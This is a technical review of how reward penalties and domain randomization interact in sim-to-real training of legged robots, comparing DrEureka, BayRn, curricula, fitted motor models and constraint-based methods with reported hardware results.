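| Parameter | Searched | Feasible | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass, kg | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Motor strength, relative to default | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Shift in centre of mass, m | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Push, m/s | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Joint damping | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

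The test cut the interval for the centre of mass by a factor of 100, but it ruled out no friction values, so the language model had to rely on its general knowledge of floors for friction.

Testing one parameter at a time can miss combinations that the robot can't handle. A robot may be able to carry 5 kg with normal motors and run unloaded with motors at half strength, but not carry 5 kg with motors at half strength. Training on the full range found feasible for each parameter would include such combinations.

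DrEureka's ranges depend on the reward, because a different reward would have produced a different policy with different limits. But DrEureka does not revise the reward after choosing the ranges. If random pushes made one of the safety terms unnecessary or too weak, the procedure would not detect it. An engineer could check by retraining under the new ranges, once with the penalties halved and once with them doubled.

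### Results on the real Go1

Ma and colleagues measured speed and distance on a 5-metre track. Most of their ablations kept the DrEureka reward and changed only the ranges.

| Reward | Randomization ranges | Speed, m/s | Distance, m |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrEureka | Chosen by the language model, average | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by the language model, best | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
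| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | Full feasible ranges | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka | Random choice within the feasible ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by the language model without feasible ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka | None | 0 | 0 |

The average of 1.66 m/s is the fairer figure for DrEureka, because the team could identify the best design only by testing all 16 on the robot. It is well above the 1.35 m/s that the same reward achieved with human-designed ranges. An engineer had chosen those ranges for a different reward, which may partly explain the gap.

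Training on the full feasible ranges made the robot slower and increased its hip torques. Ma and colleagues included this ablation partly to represent automatic domain randomization, which also looks for the limits of what a policy can handle but trains on everything inside them. They attribute the overexertion to wide ranges, especially for friction. Narrower ranges reduced the torque without changing the reward. The reward has no torque term, and they did not test whether adding one would have made the full ranges usable.

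Without feasible ranges, the policies failed more severely. Of the 16 policies, 15 moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately tripped the robot's motor protection. The team counted each of the 15 as 0 m/s, so the average of 0.09 m/s means that the remaining one ran at about 1.4 m/s. The reward could therefore still work if the ranges happened to suit it. Showing the language model the raw search intervals instead was no better, with an average of 0.08 m/s.

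All these policies had the same smoothness factor, which had been adequate in a fixed simulator but did not prevent jerky motion here. This is strong evidence that weights chosen without randomization may not suit a randomized simulator. A larger smoothness factor might have helped, but training was also unstable in simulation, so some randomization ranges were probably too wide for any weight to compensate.

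### What the reward ablations separate

Plain Eureka's policy failed completely on the robot, but it lacked both the safety instructions and randomization, so comparing it with the full DrEureka method can't show which omission mattered. An appendix gives a cleaner comparison between policies trained on rewards written with and without the safety instructions, both without randomization. With the instructions, the policy ran at 1.70 m/s in simulation and 1.21 m/s on the robot. Without them, it ran at 1.83 m/s in simulation, but the robot fell face-first at the starting line.

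The failed policy had learned to drag three feet and a hip along the ground. Its reward was

r = exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25|aₜ − aₜ₋₁| − 0.25‖ω‖

where ω is the torso's rate of rotation. Because this reward already penalized abrupt commands, the decisive additions were probably the terms for height, orientation and joint limits.

Ma and colleagues never trained plain Eureka's reward with randomization, so it is unknown whether varied physics would have eliminated the dragging gait without any safety terms. The flat-ground A1 runs described earlier give a reason to doubt it, since they produced unstable gaits even though friction apparently varied. DrEureka's list of parameters for the Go1 included friction and pushes but not uneven ground.

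With the human-designed ranges, the Go1 ran at almost the same speed under the human-designed reward and the DrEureka reward, 1.32 and 1.35 m/s. The human-designed reward has 12 terms, including penalties on torque, joint acceleration and collisions and a reward for foot air time. The DrEureka reward has none of these four, so with these ranges the Go1 did not need them to run. They might still have protected the motors, and the comparison is not exact because the human-designed set-up trained the policy for many speeds.

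In simulation, the human-designed reward also depended on a curriculum that gradually raised the target speed. With a fixed target of 2 m/s and the same randomization ranges, training made little progress with the human-designed reward but was fast with the DrEureka reward. The human-designed weights had been chosen to work with that curriculum, so how well a reward works can depend as much on the order of training tasks as on the physics.

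DrEureka also dropped effort penalties in a second task, rotating a cube with the low-cost LEAP robot hand. The human-designed reward penalized torque and mechanical work. The language model's reward had four terms, for the cube's rotation, its sideways motion, drops and the fingers' distance from their starting pose. Its best policy turned the cube by 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.24 for the human design. The average over all designs was 4.67 radians, and some policies dropped the cube early. Since the randomization ranges changed along with the reward, the result doesn't show that randomization replaced the effort penalties.

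### Searching over ranges with real trials

Other methods choose the ranges using data from the physical robot. He and Xu describe two of them. SimOpt adjusts the ranges until simulated movements match recorded real ones, and needs no real-world reward. BayRn, short for Bayesian Domain Randomization, looks for the ranges that lead to the best real performance after training. Changing the reward weights may therefore require repeating the BayRn search, while SimOpt's ranges should stay roughly valid.

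BayRn first trains policies with a few sets of randomization ranges and tests each policy on the robot. It then fits a statistical model that predicts real performance from the ranges, uses the model to pick a promising new set, and repeats. In *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020), BayRn had higher median performance and less variation than the comparison methods on two physical tasks.

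Ma and colleagues compared DrEureka with BayRn and the cross-entropy method. The cross-entropy method draws several sets of ranges, keeps the ones that do best on the robot, and draws the next sets near those. Each method could test 16 sets of ranges, all with the DrEureka reward. Within the feasible limits, the cross-entropy method reached 1.46 m/s and BayRn reached 1.28 m/s. Without those limits, the cross-entropy method never got the robot to move. DrEureka took about 3 hours because it could train all its policies in parallel, while the cross-entropy method took 10 hours and BayRn took 20.

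Either search could also include reward weights. DrEureka's 13 randomized parameters have 26 range limits, and its reward has four coefficients in the exponents, so a joint search would have to choose only four more numbers, 30 instead of 26, although 16 real trials are very few for choosing even 26. A joint search is so large for DrEureka because it also looks for the form of the reward, which can be any piece of code. An engineer who keeps the reward terms and tunes only their weights has a much smaller search.

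Measuring the robot first can shrink the tuning problem further. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) trained policies to control a simulated pendulum whose mass and length were unknown. A second simulator stood in for the real pendulum. They varied the number of measurement runs and the width of the randomization range but kept the reward fixed.

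Without measurements, the average score was between −771 and −717 at every randomization width (closer to zero is better). Even a range certain to include the true values scored only −749. With no randomization, ten measurement runs raised the average to −344. Whenever measurements were used, the widest range, 50% either way, scored 165 to 198 points lower than no randomization.

If the best range after measurement has no width, randomization can't replace any penalties. But Rizvi and Tomar chose a case that favours measurement, with only two unknowns and a simulator that used the right equations. They expect randomization to be more useful when the simulator leaves out effects such as backlash or delay.

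### Raising penalties and ranges during training

Engineers can start training with light penalties and narrow randomization ranges and increase both over time, instead of searching for one fixed combination. If penalties are at full strength from the start, a robot that often falls could learn to stand still, as in the earlier walking example. Narrow ranges also help by raising the early success rate.

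*Investigating The Influence Of Curriculum Learning On Quadrupedal Parkour*, by Magnus, Arenz and Bohlinger, tested this on a simulated Unitree Go2 that had to climb boxes. One number, β, sets the difficulty from 0 to 1. The box height is 0.02 + 0.43β metres. Every penalty is β times its full size, and each randomization range grows from its midpoint at β = 0 to its full width at β = 1. β rises by 1/200 when the robot completes a course at its current maximum height, and drops by the same amount when the robot falls well short.

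The experiment compared four versions of training, and the box height grew with β in all of them. In one version, the penalties and randomization ranges also grew with β. In the other three, the penalties, the ranges or both stayed at full size from the start.

| What grows with β, besides the box | Final β | Box height |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties and ranges | 0.93 | 42 cm |
| Ranges only | 0.86 | 39 cm |
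| Penalties only | 0.69 | 32 cm |
| Neither | 0.71 | 33 cm |

This is one of the few experiments that varies both the reward and the randomization. Increasing the penalties during training raised the final β by 0.07 when the randomization ranges also grew, but made almost no difference when the ranges were wide from the start. Light early penalties sped up the first part of training in both cases, but with full randomization this did not lead to higher boxes.

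The main advantage of growing both the weights and the ranges was faster training. That version levelled off after 1.35 billion training steps, whereas the version that grew only the ranges was still improving after 3 billion. Their final policies had similar success rates over the full range of box heights. All four versions were moving toward the same final weights and ranges, so the experiment tests when to apply those values, not which values are best.

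Magnus and colleagues tested one policy on a real Go2 with a 27.5 cm box. It succeeded in all ten attempts at 0.4 m/s and less often at higher speeds. They suspect that errors in the height map the robot received caused the failures, but have not confirmed this. The 15-minute humanoid recipe increases its penalties during training.

### Automated tuning in 2025 and 2026

Many engineers alternate by hand, adjusting the environment until training works, then the weights, then the environment again. Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, had an AI coding agent do this for a simulated quadruped on rough terrain, in more than 70 training runs. The agent first had to replace the terrain, because boxes and stairs made the simulator hang. It then added four reward terms, but with penalties so heavy that the policies collapsed immediately. With moderate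 penalties, the robot learned to walk.

Later runs changed one weight at a time. A smaller gait reward and a heavier height penalty each improved speed tracking, and combining them with a heavier orientation penalty lowered the error slightly, from 0.271 to 0.266. The rise in total reward from about 7 to 116 over the first eight rounds means little, because the agent was changing the reward itself. The project shows that an agent can carry out this kind of alternation, but not whether the best weights depended on the randomization ranges, because the reported changes were to terrain and rewards.

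Newer systems cover more of the process but often still choose rewards and ranges separately. In *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent designs the reward and another sets the ranges. The system fits the simulator to recorded movements of the real robot, then adjusts ranges such as object mass using feedback from a person. On four manipulation tasks, policies trained in the simulator IsaacLab succeeded in 89 to 100% of simulated trials and 50 to 90% of real ones, with ten real trials per task. Li and colleagues note that a failure on the robot may require returning to earlier stages, but their experiments don't measure how much this would help.

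*DexSim2Real* (2026) concentrates on the randomization. A vision-language model judges how realistic the simulated images look, and an evolutionary search adjusts the randomization accordingly. It reports an average success rate of 78.2% on six real manipulation tasks and better results than DrEureka on the tasks they share. How realistic the images look doesn't depend on the reward weights, so this kind of randomization can reasonably be tuned separately from them. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) compares rewards from several sources under one fixed randomization scheme, which is the reverse of DrEureka's range ablations.

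Of these systems, *AURA* (Zhu, Tanaka and Hong, 2025), built for a humanoid 0.6 m tall, comes closest to joint tuning. Its language-model agents divide training into stages and write a reward, randomization ranges and training settings for each. After every stage, another agent reviews the results and can change any of these for the next stage. The system also learns from a database of earlier runs.

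After five attempts, the policies scored about four times as high as a human-designed baseline for staying upright in simulation, and three times as high for following speed commands. The robot also walked outdoors and over a 5 cm step, but Zhu and colleagues report no success rates for these tests. Reward, ranges and settings all changed together, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the scores. The version that started from scratch eventually did better than the one that started from the human-designed reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the human reward may have kept the search near a mediocre solution, which is a risk for any engineer who inherits weights and tunes only the ranges.

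## Which penalties remain in the short rewards of 2025 and 2026?

Penalties on abrupt commands, energy use, hard landings and joint limits remain in recent short rewards, though no single reward includes all of them. There is little evidence that domain randomization made these rewards short. The project with the shortest reward, which has four terms, did not randomize the robot's own dynamics. None of the projects removed a penalty to test whether randomization had made it unnecessary. Motor measurements, recorded human motion and limits inside the controller seem to explain the short rewards better than randomization does.

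### A minimal reward that grew to twelve terms

A short reward can grow quickly, as an earlier attempt shows. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, Van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) wanted to constrain the humanoid Digit as little as possible, because a reward that prescribes when each foot should lift, like the one for Cassie, can penalize a step that would prevent a fall.

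The reward started with three kinds of term, for following the commanded speed, facing the right way and staying upright. The resulting policy hopped on both feet. Adding a reward for having only one foot on the ground made it walk instead. Eight more terms, for body height, stepping frequency, foot direction, foot position, arm position, body acceleration, command changes and torque, brought the total to twelve. The terms for command changes and torque are together worth at most 0.04 points per step, out of about 1.02 for everything except the stepping-frequency term.

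Van Marum and colleagues also retrained Digit with the same reward but different random pushes. The first policy had trained with pushes of 200 to 800 newtons that lasted 20 ms. In the physical tests, a falling weight pulled the robot with up to 214 newtons for up to half a second, and the policy failed completely at the strongest backward pull. It failed because the training pushes delivered an impulse (force times duration) of at most 16 newton-seconds, while the test pulls delivered up to 107.

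The second policy was trained with pushes that lasted 200 to 500 ms and delivered up to 100 newton-seconds. It withstood every pull, including an extra one of 258 newtons for half a second. Each walking command also lasted longer in this version, but the pushes more likely explain the improvement. An engineer who blamed the reward for the first policy's falls might have added an unnecessary thirteenth term.

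The first policy, trained with random pushes, stomped audibly. It also used more energy per metre than the manufacturer's controller, and at least 33 joules of that energy was wasted. Van Marum and colleagues suspect that the robot landed hard to be ready for a push at any moment, and they planned to emphasize small contact forces more in the next reward. If they are right, random pushes increase the need for an impact penalty. A hardware failure prevented them from measuring the second policy's energy use.

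### Three recipes from 2025

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to follow speed commands. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card. Their reward has fewer than 10 terms, compared with the more than 20 often used for humanoids, because they added a term only when they considered it necessary.

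Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, trained quadrupeds with four reward terms. Their main robots were ANYmal, the 52 kg TYTAN and the 4 kg MINIMAL. They fitted the simulated motors to measurements before training.

*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) trained a G1 to reproduce recorded human movements. Four terms reward it for matching the recording, and only three penalties remain.

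| | Seo and colleagues | Bjelonic and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task terms | Speed, turning rate, staying up | Speed and turning rate, in one term | Position, orientation, speed and rotation rate of selected body parts |
| Other terms | Action rate, default pose, upright torso, foot height, foot direction, foot crossing | Energy, foot speed at touchdown, collisions | Action rate, joint limits, self-collision |
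| Published weights | None in the paper, but the code is public | Tracking 0.2, energy −0.00016 (MINIMAL −0.00128), touchdown −0.1, collisions −1 | Equal for the four task terms |
| Randomized | Friction, mass, motor gains, command delay, pushes, terrain, and the G1's centre of mass | Friction, pushes, terrain, sensor noise | Friction, joint offsets, torso's centre of mass, disturbances |
| Hardware results | Both humanoids walked, without reported success rates | ANYmal covered 4.1 km and TYTAN 6.1 km on a battery charge | Cartwheels, sprints and spinning jumps, with occasional failures |
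| What the experiments varied | Learning algorithm and its settings | Motor model | Choice of training segments, and inputs to a later model |

These designs are stricter than their small number of terms suggests. In the four-term reward, the collision penalty covers both joint limits and thighs that hit something, and the energy term adds up three kinds of power. Seo and colleagues end an episode as soon as anything but a foot touches the ground. With their discount factor of 0.97, a robot that earns 1 point per step then loses about 33 points of future reward, so ending the episode acts as a heavy penalty on falling even though the reward has no such term. Liao and colleagues also end an episode when the robot strays too far from the recording.

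The published weights also show that the four terms have different roles. The energy term can only adjust the gait slightly, while the collision term is large enough to almost rule out certain contacts. On a running track, TYTAN used about 236 watts for locomotion at roughly 1 m/s. The reward halves this figure at that speed, so the energy penalty is about 0.019 points per step, or 5% of the 0.4 points available for tracking. A collision subtracts one point per step, which is 2.5 times the maximum tracking reward.

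### How much did randomization contribute?

Among these three projects, the one with the most randomization also has the most reward terms. This suggests that randomization is not the main reason for short rewards, but the evidence is weak because the tasks differ in difficulty. That project's humanoid must find its own way of walking, which is a harder problem than training a quadruped or a humanoid with a recording to follow.

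A second task in the 15-minute project offers a closer comparison. Seo and colleagues also trained a G1 to track human motion, using the reward structure from Liao and colleagues but randomizing more, including body mass and motor gains. They reported that the extra randomization stabilized the real robot but gave no figures. The same reward design therefore worked with both modest and strong randomization. But nobody tried dropping any of the three penalties under the stronger randomization, so whether it changes the need for them is unknown. The Laikago policies that transferred from a fixed simulator are another reason not to assume that a short reward needs randomized physics.

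Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, ran more controlled experiments on a G1. They changed one design choice at a time and kept the reward the same, with penalties on contact force, foot slip, action rate and joint limits. One variant added random forces at the hands. Its errors in body orientation and joint angles differed from the standard policy's by less than 5%, and neither policy fell in 1,024 simulated test motions. This is evidence that an engineer can add one kind of randomization without retuning the reward, but the experiments did not test whether any of the penalties could be removed.

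Replacing fixed randomization with a learned simulator has not shortened the reward either. Dai and colleagues used a neural network as the simulator and kept all 15 of the reward's original terms, including separate penalties on torque, joint acceleration, joint speed, power and action rate. To compute such terms, the network has a branch that predicts quantities the robot can't measure directly, including foot forces.

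The learned simulator helped save energy. With it, the joints used 88 watts on average in the simulated payload test, compared with 134 watts for the policy that adapted to wide randomization. A policy trained for one payload can apparently use less power than one trained for many. But the network predicts only how the robot will move, so the engineer still has to penalize power in the reward.

### What fitted motors can replace

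Bjelonic and colleagues say their fitted motor parameters made the four-term reward possible. To fit them, they suspended the robot with its legs free and moved all the joints back and forth at gradually rising frequencies for about 20 seconds. They then replayed the same commands in simulation and adjusted the simulator to match the recording, much as Sobanbabu and colleagues did for the Go2. They ran 4,096 simulators at once. For a robot with twelve joints, the fit covers 49 numbers: the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of each joint, and one delay common to all of them. Fitting them takes 10 to 24 hours.

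They then trained three ANYmal policies with identical rewards and no randomized dynamics. The first used a simulator built only from the robot's description file. The second used an existing neural-network model of the motors, and the third used the fitted parameters. When commanded to walk forward at 1 m/s, the first robot lost its balance and a safety crane had to catch it. The other two walked steadily at about 0.85 m/s.

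So the four-term reward needed a good motor model, but not this particular one. The experiment doesn't show that a longer reward would have needed it less. A smoothness penalty or randomized motor dynamics might have made the policy from the basic simulator work. Bjelonic and colleagues argue that randomization would have to be very heavy to cover such a large modelling error, especially at high stepping frequencies, but they did not train a policy that way.

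The team's explanation is most convincing for smoothness. Of the three recipes, theirs is the only one without an action-rate penalty. A fitted simulator includes the motors' inertia, damping and delay, so rapid vibration moves the legs much less than it would with ideal motors. The policy therefore gains little from vibrating, and the energy term slightly discourages it. This supports the idea that measurement can make a smoothness penalty unnecessary more than the idea that randomization can, although the team never trained with the penalty added back.

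In the same project, Bjelonic and colleagues report that ANYmal's cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight and distance, fell from 1.86 to 1.27. They attribute the saving largely to straighter knees, which they think the policy could adopt because it did not have to guard against uncertain dynamics. This fits with the fact that policies trained with wide randomization ranges crouch. However, they compared a new policy on an ANYmal D with an earlier policy on an ANYmal C, and the tests took place at 10 °C and 26 °C. It is therefore unclear how much of the saving came from leaving out randomization.

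### Recordings, symmetry and soft joints

A recorded motion can replace most of the reward terms that describe what walking should look like, as the two tasks in the 15-minute project show fairly clearly. The G1 needed terms for its pose, torso and feet to follow speed commands, but it needed none of these to follow a recording, because the recording already contains a posture, a stepping rhythm and a height for each foot. Both rewards kept the action-rate penalty.

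It may seem odd that a policy with a smooth human motion to copy still needs a smoothness penalty. The reason is that a joint can move smoothly while its motor receives jittery commands. Liao and colleagues make this more likely by using soft, heavily damped joints. Each simulated motor behaves like a spring and damper that pulls the joint towards the commanded angle, with stiffness and damping

k_p = Iω², k_d = 2ζIω

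where I is the motor's inertia as felt at the joint, ω corresponds to a natural frequency of 10 Hz, and the damping ratio ζ is 2. If a command oscillates at r times the natural frequency, a freely moving joint follows it with a relative amplitude of

1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman used the same settings with 50 commands per second. At that rate, a policy can command oscillations of up to 25 Hz, where r is 2.5 and the joint moves by only 9% of the commanded amplitude. For a slow command at 1 Hz, the joint moves by 94% of the commanded amplitude. The soft joint therefore acts as a low-pass filter, and the policy gains little by vibrating.

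The action-rate penalty is still useful for limiting heat and wear in the motor. In both projects, a command of size 1 corresponds to a quarter of the motor's maximum torque when the joint is at rest in its reference position. If the command oscillates between +1 and −1 at 25 Hz, the motor exerts about 14% of its maximum torque in alternating directions while the joint barely moves. The tracking reward hardly changes, so it does little to discourage this oscillation.

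Amadio and Mingo Hoffman also trained a variant with the same reward but generally stiffer joints. Some of its errors in body orientation and joint angles rose and others fell, by 3 to 8%. They did not vary the action-rate penalty, so we can't tell whether soft joints would have allowed a lighter one.

Seo and colleagues built a different constraint into the policy, bounding each command by the distance from the joint's default position to its limit. Once they had chosen the other training settings, training was stable without these bounds too, but they kept the bounds in case other robots needed them.

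Seo and colleagues also trained on a copy of the robot's experience with left and right swapped, to encourage a symmetric gait. This may replace terms against limping or dragging one leg, faults that Rudin and colleagues had to remove by tuning reward weights. Seo and colleagues report that the swapped data sped up learning, but they don't say whether the robot would have needed another reward term without it. Encouraging symmetry can't replace a penalty on impact or energy use, because a robot can walk symmetrically while stomping or wasting energy.

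### Costs that are missing from the simulator

Energy and impact penalties remain mainly because an ordinary simulator doesn't model heat, wear or noise. Randomizing friction or mass doesn't change this, as with the stomping gait in the earlier example.

The energy term used by Bjelonic and colleagues shows what is missing. The electrical power that a motor turns into heat is

P = τ²R / (n²k²)

where τ is the torque at the joint, R is the resistance of the motor's coil, n is the gear ratio and k is the torque that the motor produces per ampere. For TYTAN's hip, with R = 1.04 ohms, n = 5.6 and k = 0.59, a torque of 50 newton-metres produces about 240 watts of heat, and 100 newton-metres produces about 950. A policy trained without any effort term has no reason to prefer the lower torque if both let it follow the command.

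This formula takes some guesswork out of the reward because it converts torque into watts, but Bjelonic and colleagues still had to choose the weight that sets how many watts are worth a given error in speed. They made that weight eight times larger for MINIMAL than for the two heavier robots.

Impact penalties discourage a policy from stopping a swinging leg by slamming the foot into the ground, which takes no motor effort. Bjelonic and colleagues penalize foot speed at touchdown because such braking wears the gears and makes noise. Cha and colleagues penalize the humanoid TOCABI for landing forces above 1,100 newtons, about 12% more than the robot's weight, and for feet that move vertically at more than 1.5 m/s near the ground. *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to walk and handle objects, adds a penalty for foot speeds above 1.75 m/s in walking or 0.5 m/s in manipulation because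 the task reward can encourage quick movements.

Joint-limit penalties have a similar purpose. A simulated joint can hit its end stop thousands of times without damage, so the policy can also use the stop to brake the joint. On a real robot, the same impact can damage the gearbox.

The smoothness terms are harder to classify because one term can serve several purposes. Even if a policy transfers to the real robot without them, they may still benefit the motors. Liao and colleagues call their three penalties critical for matching simulation to reality, but published no run without them.

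Most of these penalties hinder learning early in training, which suggests that they are not there to help the robot learn. Seo and colleagues raise their penalties as the robot stays upright for longer. In the four-term reward, the energy and touchdown penalties start at zero and typically reach half strength after 500 training iterations and three quarters after 1,000. *GeCCo* also starts its penalties at zero and increases them as the task gets harder.

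Longer rewards also remain common. Two quadruped projects from 2026, *Isaac Sim-to-Real* and *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, each use 14 terms. The second penalizes joint torque, power and acceleration separately, along with the first and second differences of the command. These quantities tend to rise and fall together, so some of the terms may be redundant. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, the penalty on foot force is 0.00002 times the squared force, so a landing of 300 newtons on one foot subtracts 1.8 points, more than a third of the maximum reward for following the commanded speed.

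### Constraints instead of penalties

An engineer can also express a preference as a constraint instead of a reward term. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) used eleven constraints and only three reward terms, which were for following commands, low torque and smooth commands. Some constraints limit how often something may happen, such as joints leaving their permitted range no more than 2.5% of the time. Others limit an average, such as keeping the average speed of feet in contact with the ground within 0.2 m/s.

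Training then maximizes

J(π) + (1/t) Σₖ log(dₖ − Cₖ(π))

where J is the expected total reward, Cₖ is the amount of the unwanted quantity k, dₖ is its limit, and t sets how sharply the constraint acts. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as Cₖ approaches dₖ. Its slope shows how the constraint relates to a reward weight. A small increase in Cₖ reduces the objective as much as a penalty with weight

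1 / (t(dₖ − Cₖ))

would. For a limit of 0.025, this weight is 50/t when C is 0.005 and 1,000/t when C is 0.024. The constraint barely matters to a policy far from the limit, and becomes 20 times stronger near it. If the policy starts outside a limit, the method temporarily loosens that limit and tightens it as the policy improves.

Constraints could be useful when the randomization ranges change. If rough ground already makes the robot lift its feet, a constraint on foot clearance automatically has less effect, whereas a fixed penalty keeps the same weight. If slippery floors make the feet slide more, the constraint on sliding has more effect. Kim and colleagues randomized friction, motor gains, delay and several other properties, but they did not compare different ranges, so this advantage remains untested.

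In simulation, the method worked for six quadrupeds and the humanoid Atlas, which ranged in mass from 11 to 135 kg. Of the three reward weights, only the one on torque changed between robots. Every constraint was still satisfied when the torque or smoothness weight was doubled. Two of the quadrupeds, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, also walked on difficult ground outdoors. In about 25 minutes of data from Raibo, joint angles were outside the permitted range 0.7% of the time, joint speeds 0.1% and torques 0.2%, all well below the allowed 2.5%.

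Bjelonic and colleagues object that constraints move part of the tuning to the choice and scaling of the limits. Earlier work by Kim and colleagues supports this objection. They adjusted the limits on body height and foot clearance to each robot's size, allowed Atlas a contact speed of 0.5 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s, and set the range of Atlas's hip joints by hand after watching videos of the robot. The training method also has its own settings. When they raised one of these, t, from 100 to 1,000, the measure of unwanted body motion rose to 0.45, above its limit of 0.35.

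Even so, tuning a limit is usually easier than tuning a weight. An engineer who wants the feet to rise 7 cm can enter 7 cm, and can read torque and speed limits from the robot's description file. With a weight, the engineer has to train the policy to find out how high the feet will rise.

Constraints also don't distinguish among permitted motions. A torque limit keeps the motor within its rating, but a policy could still run just below that rating continuously. This may be why Kim and colleagues kept torque in the reward. They also kept smoothness in the reward to prevent motor vibration on the real robot, even though they had randomized the delay. Lipschitz-constrained policies move the smoothness requirement out of the reward but add another coefficient to choose.

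For joint limits, Bjelonic and colleagues use a rule in the controller that needs no reward weight. It applies when a joint at angle q has passed a soft limit and the commanded angle q̂ lies beyond the hard limit. The controller then replaces the command by

q̂ − (q − q_soft)/(q_hard − q_soft) × (q̂ − q_hard)

Suppose the soft limit is 1.0 radian, the hard limit is 1.2 and the policy commands 1.6. When the joint reaches 1.1, the controller lowers the command to 1.4. At 1.2 it lowers the command to 1.2, so the motor no longer pushes towards the stop. The policy can still move the joint away from the limit at any time.

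This rule also runs on the hardware, whereas a penalty affects the robot only through training. The rule protects the hardware from commands that the policy never produced in simulation, but it can't stop a fast-moving leg's momentum from carrying it into the end stop. The four-term reward still penalizes joints that reach their limits.
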